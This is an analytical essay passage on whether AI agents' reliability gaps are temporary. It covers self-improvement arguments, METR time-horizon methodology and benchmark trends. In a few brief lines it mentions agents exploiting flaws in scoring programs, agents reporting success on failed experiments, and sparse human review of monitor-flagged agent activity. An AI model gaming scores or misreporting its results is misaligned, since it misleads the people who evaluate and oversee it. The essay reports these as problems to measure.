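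Karpathy's rule may also be too optimistic. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, accuracy on standard tests mostly follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of computing power. Near the top of such a curve, each nine multiplies the computing power required by the same factor, whereas under Karpathy's rule it would only add the same amount. The essay estimates that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms) has grown about tenfold a year since 2022. If each nine took a hundred times as much effective compute, agents would gain one every two years while that growth lasted, and far more slowly once it ended. This calculation is only an illustration, and according to the essay nobody can forecast reliability with any real confidence. Karpathy takes his rule from cars and Gorman takes it from high-integrity software, so neither source shows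 how much work a nine takes for a language-model agent.

Patel raised several objections to the comparison with cars. People often say that self-driving took so long because failures on the road do so much harm. A human driver makes a mistake only about once in 400,000 miles, or seven years, and a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. But Karpathy had already argued that mistakes in production code can be just as harmful, since a careless one can leak the personal details of millions of people. Patel also pointed out that much of the work on cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Moving an agent into a new profession might then be like moving a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not sure how much of this ability the models really have, since they still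 have many gaps. He agreed that software spreads much more easily, because another copy of a model costs far less than another car.

Patel's objections are strongest for work that people can check or undo, such as a draft that someone can throw away and have the agent redo. They give less reason to expect that agents will soon handle work such as paying invoices or changing a live database, where a single error may be expensive. Driverless cars also show how easy it is to claim success too soon. Karpathy believed that remote staff, out of sight, were still helping Waymo's cars. An agent would likewise look more reliable than it is if a hidden human reviewed its output.

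Karpathy's experience changed quickly after that interview. Fortune (2026) reported that by December 2025 he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it to agents, and that he told a podcast in March he had hardly typed a line since. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI-edited account of a talk, he recalls that the agents' code kept coming out fine until he couldn't remember when he had last corrected it. If that impression is accurate, programming agents may have gained most of a nine of reliability in a few months, and Tesla's pace is a poor guide to theirs. But this is one expert's impression from tasks he chose himself, and he did not measure a failure rate.

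The same talk includes an example of what the later nines involve. An agent was building a payment system for MenuGen, Karpathy's app that illustrates restaurant menus, and it matched purchases to user accounts by email address. The code was plausible, but a customer may pay with one address and log in with another. A person had to notice that each user needed a permanent identifier. Karpathy still called agents fallible, and advised professional teams to write detailed specifications, inspect every change and control what the agents are allowed to do. The agents he described fell far short of the employee he had in mind in October. By June he had joined Anthropic, according to Caixin's *【商圈】超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026), so he now has a commercial interest in whether people think the limitations will last.

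### Slow institutions

Self-driving cars continued to face delays after the technology became good enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) observe that people resist these cars even though they are safer than human drivers. They expect AI in general to follow this pattern. They think its capabilities will continue to improve quickly, but that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on those improvements.

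The "quadrant" is part of a chart that plots how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many AI executives take the power seriously and ignore the obstacles, and so do some of their harshest critics. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions tend to do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and have started a research organization, STABL, to work from that position. In their example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Many people end the discussion there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask how regulators could make testing faster.

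Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treat AI as a technology like electricity and the internet, which they call normal despite their large effects, and not as a separate species or an autonomous superintelligence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is a correct way to think about AI's impacts unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement intervenes. He added that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

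These claims about AI's effects are compatible with almost any forecast of what agents will be able to do. Suppose an agent becomes reliable enough in 2028 to keep a company's accounts, but the company then takes six years to change its contracts, insurance and staffing. Kapoor and colleagues would have been right about the pace of change, and people who expected the agent's weaknesses to disappear would also have been right. The "missing quadrant" essay therefore doesn't predict that agents will stay unreliable. It comes closest to doing so when it describes a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to verify and its results on open-ended ones.

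For the same reason, slow economic effects are poor evidence that agents are weak. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a 2026 study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but releases of finished products by only 30%, and had no appreciable effect on how much people used apps. The essay takes these results as a sign that agents are unreliable, because software developers have already overcome many of the difficulties of adopting AI. But the same results could arise if companies were slow to reorganize how they review and release code, or if users had no time for more apps. Only direct measurements of how often agents fail could distinguish between these explanations.

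Slow adoption could still make the technical weaknesses last longer. If companies take years to find a use for agents that already work, developers' revenue will grow more slowly, and they will have less to spend on fixing the remaining failures.

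## The argument from self-improvement, premise by premise

Estimates such as Karpathy's decade assume that AI research will continue at roughly the pace that people can sustain. Those who argue from self-improvement reject that assumption, because AI now does some of the research. Their argument has five steps, although few of them spell out all five:

1. AI can do a growing share of AI research.
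2. This makes AI progress faster overall.
3. Faster progress produces AI that is better still at research, so the speed-up at least holds and may grow.
4. The faster progress reaches the weaknesses that agents have now.
5. Those weaknesses will therefore disappear sooner than past trends suggest.

The last step is the conclusion, and the argument for it fails if any earlier step is false. A laboratory might hand most of its programming to AI but spend the time saved waiting for chips, so that overall progress is no faster. Or progress might double in speed but consist mostly of better mathematics, leaving agents as bad as before at noticing their own mistakes.

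### From Good to the AI companies

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Because his argument starts from a machine that outdoes people at everything, it is a poor guide to the systems of 2026, which do some research tasks very well and fail at errands.

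In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen once an AI began to rewrite its own algorithms, and compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. In a follow-up post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the bond costs $10,000 and pays $500 a year. An owner who spends the interest gets $500 every year, but one who uses it to buy more bonds at the same rate earns over $800 a year after ten years and over $2,100 after thirty. The income represents the pace of research. AI that makes researchers faster by a fixed amount corresponds to the constant $500, while AI that keeps producing better AI researchers corresponds to the growing income from reinvestment.

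Yudkowsky thought that AI self-improvement would either peter out or "go FOOM", meaning speed up enormously. He argued that it would stay at a pace people could follow only if diminishing returns balanced it almost exactly, which he considered improbable. One reader answered that self-improvement would begin gently if people added skills to an AI one at a time. Events since 2023 look more like the reader's version, since AI has taken over research tasks piece by piece and progress has neither stalled nor exploded. Yudkowsky could reply that people still choose the research questions, so AI is not yet carrying out the whole process he described.

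By June 2026 Anthropic was applying the idea to its own work. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark recall that the company's staff at first wrote all their code themselves, then copied snippets from chatbots, then had agents edit whole files. Now agents run code and pass hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which Favaro and Clark call "closing the loop", an AI system would design and develop its own successor without people. This is what they mean by recursive self-improvement, and they write that it has not happened and is not inevitable. They think the company is probably heading for something less extreme, in which AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results.

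In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a fairly modest standard. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

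OpenAI's published goal for 2028 is more ambitious, but it still describes a researcher that works under human supervision. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that the leading companies expect to have no people left in the loop between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's goal does not go that far, and the company says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

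### How much of the research AI runs

"Self-improvement" can describe very different arrangements. In the simplest, people use AI as a tool. A researcher with an idea for a cheaper way to train models asks an agent to write the code, then decides which experiments to run and what the results mean.

In a more advanced arrangement, AI runs the research and people direct it. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. But the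 result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. AI can therefore do impressive research without improving the next generation of models.

In a closed loop, AI would also choose the problems, judge the results and decide what to build, with nobody approving its decisions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all study less complete automation. Typically an automatic signal, such as test results, guides the improvement while people check the outcome.

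The share of research that AI does has grown quickly. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that agents did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised and approved the output. OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work in mid-August and 5.7 by November, measured by how long the agents ran rather than how much they achieved.

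AI's progress through the parts of the job is uneven. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open mathematics and search model, rates the autonomy of AI in its developers' own workflow on a scale from one to five. Running experiments and deploying models reached level four, at which AI plans and repeats the work within goals that people set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms stayed around level two and never passed level three. People can also give up most of the checking while still making the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues report that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for possible harm, and that people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still decide whether to release a model.

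How much faster research can get depends on what people still do. Let h be the share of the original working time that went on tasks people keep for themselves, and let s be how many times faster AI makes everything else. The overall speed-up is then

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If AI makes its part of the work ten times faster but people still do half of the original work, research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could only double its speed. If people do only a tenth, research goes 5.3 times as fast, and at most ten times. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, from computer design. Anthropic has already encountered it, as human code review became a bottleneck once agents wrote so much of the code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that saving effort at one stage does not necessarily shorten the whole development cycle. A closed loop would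 remove the limit that people impose, but experiments would still take time and chips.

When people use AI as a tool, it needs to do only part of the research, but the speed-up is probably small. When AI works under human direction, it has to do most of the research, and the speed-up can be several-fold. In a closed loop, AI has to do all of the research, including the judging and choosing, where it is weakest, and only then could progress accelerate without waiting for people. Under all three arrangements, someone who expects agents' weaknesses to disappear sooner still has to show that the extra progress would include progress on those weaknesses.

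### The argument without an explosion

The conclusion is only that the weaknesses will disappear sooner than past trends suggest. This requires a real speed-up that lasts a few years, but the speed-up doesn't have to grow, and people can stay in charge. In the earlier example, where the failure rate halves every year, the agent would reach one failure in a thousand in the summer of 2033. If AI makes that progress one and a half times as fast and the speed-up stays constant, the agent would get there in the spring of 2031. The weakness would then count as temporary on a five-year standard, even without an intelligence explosion.

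A modest speed-up in research helps much less with a weakness that needs a new method. If the method would otherwise arrive at the end of 2045, research that goes one and a half times as fast would bring it forward to 2039. Getting it by the end of 2031 would require research to go almost four times as fast throughout. Much of the disagreement about whether progress will feed on itself therefore matters only for weaknesses that present methods will not fix, which may include the inability to learn on the job.

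Favaro and Clark make a similar case for the modest version. They argue that even if Claude never learns to choose good research questions, each person at Anthropic can steer far more work than before, and that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They add that this implies "compounding acceleration", which goes further than their argument supports. If every researcher can steer four times as much work, research may move faster, but that alone does not make the next gain any easier, just as the interest on Yudkowsky's bond does not compound unless it is reinvested.

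A steady speed-up could also fade. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about the reaction to Anthropic's essay, Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett points to shortages of data and computing power. If chips rather than researchers' time limit the work, more agents will mostly lengthen the queue for experiments. Recent growth models try to determine whether AI can improve fast enough to overcome these shortages.

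### Is there a "self" to improve?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The agents at a laboratory are many copies with the same training, and something has to give them a signal that separates better work from worse. He compares a fully enclosed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into noise. On this account, self-improvement is a process that depends on whatever supplies its signals and variety, rather than a self improving itself.

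The argument doesn't require a single AI that improves itself. If a model helps people build a better model, and the better model helps more, there is feedback whether or not the two models are in any sense the same. Long before Salvaggio wrote, a reader of *Hard Takeoff* replied that if an AI can write a better AI, it doesn't matter whether anyone calls the new code its "self". In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts as self-improvement both AI that edits its own files and AI that builds an entirely new system. He even includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

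Salvaggio's point about signals is harder to answer. He cites Chen and colleagues, who observe that any process of self-improvement relies on an automatic signal in place of a human judge. They rank these signals, from programs that check proofs at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that systems improve themselves most where the signal is strongest. Salvaggio also describes an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, but not yet published. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

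This is good evidence against a closed loop with the agents in that experiment. It is weaker evidence against the modest version, because a person who directs the research can tell the agent to start again. But if AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, faster research may widen the gap between that work and everything else.

### The step that often goes unstated

Good did not need to argue that faster progress would fix his machine's weaknesses, because he defined the machine as having none. Later writers often drop that definition but still assume that faster progress would fix the weaknesses. In November 2026, as Salvaggio reports, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and that this would lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Favaro and Clark do state the step from AI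 research to other fields, in a single sentence. They expect the skills of a system that can automate AI research to transfer to the rest of science, but offer no evidence for this there.

People probably skip this step because it is convenient to speak of AI's "capability" as one quantity that rises as a whole. Ord uses a single letter for it in his equations. He also points out that in recent models the letter often stands for computational efficiency, because intelligence is hard to measure. These models, he says, describe an "efficiency explosion". In such a model, AI could need less and less computing power for the same work while still making the same mistakes.

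The extra progress could plausibly reach some of the weaknesses, because AI companies suffer from them too. An agent that loses its way after six hours, or reports success when an experiment has failed, wastes their researchers' time. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input. So the companies have a strong incentive to make agents more consistent and better at handling long tasks and catching their own errors. These improvements could carry over to agents used by accountants or office managers.

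The case is weaker for work that is hard to check. Choosing which research questions matter is work of this kind, because a bad choice may take months to show. AI would have to get good at making these choices before the loop could close, so a closed loop cannot be what first makes AI good at them. This problem does not arise if people direct the research, but they would still need some way to tell whether the AI's judgement was improving. Other weaknesses, such as poor handling of conflicting records and difficult customers, may matter so little to AI research that the companies have no internal reason to fix them quickly. Judging how far the gains spread requires evidence about hard-to-check work.

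### What can be tested now

Whether AI does a growing share of AI research is a question of fact. Companies can record which tasks agents complete and how often people have to step in, and outsiders can give agents research problems and grade the results. Whether this speeds up overall progress is also a question of fact, but it is harder to answer because computing power has been growing at the same time. OpenAI notes that its researchers ran more experiments in 2026 partly because they had more chips. METR still estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, mostly because of AI's help.

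The claim that the speed-up will last or grow can be only partly tested. Researchers can check whether each new model has sped up research more than the one before, but a few generations of models cannot show what the next ones will do. The claim that faster progress extends to agents' present weaknesses can be tested by comparing how quickly each weakness shrank before and after research sped up. A rising average score would not be enough to support this claim, since gains in mathematics and programming could account for all of the rise.

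## How fast agents have improved on tests

To judge whether AI has sped up AI progress, we need to know how fast progress was before. For agents, most people rely on a chart by METR that plots the time horizon of each leading model against its release date. In 2019 the best models could do tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by November 2026 they could do some that take a working week. Scores have also risen quickly on tests of freelance work, unfamiliar puzzles and computer use, though scores can rise for reasons other than models becoming more capable.

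### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, using the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people usually attempt each task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

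METR then runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. The scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious successes and rescore any that the agent achieved by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve of the success rate against task length. It uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. If p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, then

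ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method and defined the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which p is one half. At that length the left side of the equation is zero, which gives

50% time horizon = 2^(α / β)

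In August 2025, for example, METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80% of the time at tasks that take 25 minutes. Fitting the curve to those two points gives an α of about 4 and a β of about 0.56, which implies that GPT-5 would succeed at about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR timed came to each task without any background, as a new employee or a freelancer might. Someone who already knew the project would need less time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon cannot do everything that an experienced employee does in two hours. The tasks are also well specified, unlike most office work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

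### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days (with an interval of 107 to 161) when measured from 2023, and 89 days when measured from 2024.

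Some of this extra speed came from the choice of tasks. The old set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend line became steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new set is better overall, but that its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

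METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). The new test suite includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

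Independent checks suggest that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their lengths in hours. METR treats the times humans take to complete tasks as exact, even where few people attempted a task. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error of that kind would shift all the models together. With a doubling time of 131 days, it would change the date at which agents reach a given task length by about five months, but not the growth rate.

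If only the strongest people succeed at the hardest tasks, METR's human completion times for those tasks are too short. METR would then have underestimated the time horizons of recent models, and the trend would be steeper than it measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 131-day figure includes this easy stretch because it starts with GPT-4, which had a horizon of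 about four minutes. The growth from half an hour to a working week does not include it. It is unknown whether there is another easy stretch among week-long tasks, because almost nobody has been able to measure them.

### When agents would manage month-long tasks

To project the trend forward, one counts the doublings between the present horizon and the target:

days needed = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon)

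Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or five and a third hours. A working month of 160 hours is 30 times as long, which is about 4.9 doublings. If each doubling takes 196 days, agents would reach month-long tasks after about 960 days, in July 2028. If each takes 131 days, they would get there after about 640 days, in August 2027.

A year of further results fits the faster pace better. By 20 November 2026, the old seven-month pace would have produced a horizon of about 19 hours, and the faster pace about 36. METR's new figure is a working week, or about 40 hours. The tasks changed in the meantime, so the comparison is not clean, but the new figure is hard to reconcile with the seven-month pace. Starting from 40 hours, a working month of about 160 hours is only two doublings away, so the choice of pace has much less effect on when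 agents would reach it.

| Doubling time | From 5⅓ hours in November 2025 | From 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| 131 days | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| 110 days | May 2027 | June 2027 |

If the estimate of the present horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the horizon could be 17 hours. The dates in the second column would then be four to eight months later, but every date in the table would still fall well before the end of 2031. So for software tasks with a clear goal, agents' difficulty with long tasks looks temporary on any of these trends, provided that growth does not slow sharply. The dates are for when agents succeed half the time, and more reliable success comes later.

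### Why the measure is running out

METR can locate the 50% point accurately only if its suite has many tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 it had few. *Time Horizon 1.1* contained 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other times were estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

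When an agent fails at so few tasks, a handful of runs can determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the second interval is about six and a half times the bottom, a gap equal to nearly a year of progress if time horizons double every 131 days. By then the slower trend implied about 10 hours and the faster one about 13. Both are inside the interval, so the estimate doesn't distinguish between them.

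Wrong scores also matter more when there are so few long tasks. METR's reviewers judged some successes on long tasks illegitimate. One undeserved success barely moves the estimate if a suite has 100 tasks near an agent's limit, but it may move the estimate a lot if there are only ten. The checks also take time, and an evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR skips some models altogether. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 without estimates, so the chart is an incomplete record of the best models.

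The tasks METR added in November let its test measure longer work than before, but timing people on work this long is expensive. Four attempts at a month-long task would take four months of expert time. METR has therefore had to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks, and has turned partly to other measures, such as the capability index it used to study progress at Anthropic.

Cotra suspects that the idea of a time horizon may break down once tasks take several weeks. Debugging a failing test is hard to share because each step depends on the last, but a team can usually divide a month-long project into parts. She compares many long projects to a school test with a hundred arithmetic questions, which is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. METR tries to keep such bundles out of its suite, and would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done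 a thousand times.

If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, partly because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do. She adds that it isn't clear how far this will go. One of her colleagues suggests measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would distinguish work that is merely long from work that can't be divided.

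### Results on other tests

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test of the same name that gives an agent real freelance projects that clients have paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's, so it does not depend on timing people. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose sixteenfold in just over a year, though the strongest agent still falls short of the professional on almost six projects in ten.

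The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) tests whether an agent can cope with something unfamiliar. It gives the agent small interactive puzzles without explaining the rules, which the agent must work out by acting and seeing what changes. At launch, people could solve every puzzle, and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. On a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

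Its predecessor GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9% with such an adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, points out that OpenAI's launch chart compared this result with those of older models that had no adapter. Products such as ChatGPT normally keep the model's reasoning, so the adapted setup may well be closer to ordinary use, but a comparison is fair only if all the models use the same setup. The ARC Prize team called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

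OSWorld 2.0 measures how well an agent operates a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% and takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The score rose by only about seven points, but the time per task fell by almost half.

Percentage scores are more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how far apart they are. A small improvement in a model can raise its score from near zero to near 100% in one release if most of the test's tasks are about equally hard, but may add only a few points if their difficulty varies widely. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to 79% in eight months therefore doesn't show that agents became about 80 times as good at unfamiliar problems. Once a model scores 100%, the test also can't show how much more it could do.

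### What explains the gains

Scores may rise because the model's abilities have really improved, but also because developers have trained it for that kind of test, given it a better scaffold, or spent more on each task. These explanations can all be true at once, and the evidence for each differs from test to test.

Better scaffolds explain little of the growth in METR's time horizons. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to a public system called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimate for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 94 minutes to 78, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, so the scaffold has some effect. But that effect is tiny compared with the roughly 600-fold growth from GPT-4's four minutes to a working week. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's adapter adds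 about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Without it, the model still scores 70 points more than the best models did in March.

Spending is harder to separate from ability, because reasoning models do better when they have more time to think. On OSWorld 2.0, at least, the higher score came with less time per task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests this more strictly by making the model answer with no chain of thought ("no-CoT"), meaning without first writing out its working. It puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon under this condition at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the tasks were nearly too easy to give a firm figure. A model that can do a task that takes a person 15 minutes without writing out its working does not owe its score to longer thinking alone.

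Training aimed at the test is the hardest explanation to rule out. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but they can still train on thousands of similar tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, and most of METR's tasks are of this kind. If the gains came mainly from such training, we would expect much slower progress on other work.

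METR's November results show some sign of this. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers assessed. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. Yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The models' judgement therefore improved, from a low starting point. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

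Results from real workplaces are also much weaker than the test scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capability index, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written code that passes one popular programming test.

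*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the largest gap. It compares projections of METR's 80% time horizon with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. The projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend as METR's tests, doubling every 131 days, a factor of 33 would put it almost two years behind. Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026.

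This is good evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, which METR also advises against. It is weaker evidence against the trend on the tests, because the two sets of figures come from different tasks, and staff may prefer to give an agent short pieces of work even when it could do more. The Remote Labor Index, whose projects come from paying clients, also counts against the idea that agents have improved only on artificial tests. Some of the gains therefore seem to extend beyond tasks that a program can score, but METR's chart doesn't show how fast agents are improving on those other tasks.

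### How past forecasts turned out

Some forecasts of rapid progress have come true late. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, included a version in which time horizons grow ever faster. That version predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, according to tdko, a forum user who checked the predictions that August, when GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. At the end of the year, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours even at a 50% success rate, so the forecast had clearly missed. *AI 2027* also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of August, but the best model had scored about 75%.

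In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached barely a quarter of that, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours the following February, so a forecaster who had expected this in August would have been wrong by about half a year. That is a large error for a company planning its next model, but a small one in a dispute over whether agents' limitations will last a few years or a few decades.

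More cautious forecasts have often been too low. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only about a 20% chance of one above 40 hours. METR's November figure is already close to 40 hours. A forecast for models that answer without written working was further off. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that its researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected such models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra had probably passed 7 minutes at least a year early, and may have reached 30.

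In March, Cotra raised her forecast and guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. That will probably be too high unless a newer model is far above the trend, because a horizon of 40 hours in November that doubles every 110 days would reach only about 52 hours by the end of December. Extending the 131-day trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 45 hours, which is likely to be closer than either of her guesses. She could not have used the 131-day trend in January, because METR published it two weeks after her first forecast.

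It is too early to check most of the well-known sceptical predictions. Marcus's bet with Musk concerns 2029, LeCun gave language models until January 2030, and Karpathy's decade of agents runs to 2035. In early 2026 the Wharton team projected a slowdown that could be checked sooner, and the next model's results contradicted it.

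## Whether reliability rises with capability

METR's headline figures give the length of task that agents complete half the time. That success rate is too low for most jobs, so most users care more about the length of task an agent can complete 80% or 99% of the time. If reliability rises with capability, those lengths will follow the 50% length upward after some delay. If it doesn't, agents may take on increasingly hard tasks while still failing unpredictably at easy ones.

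### How errors compound

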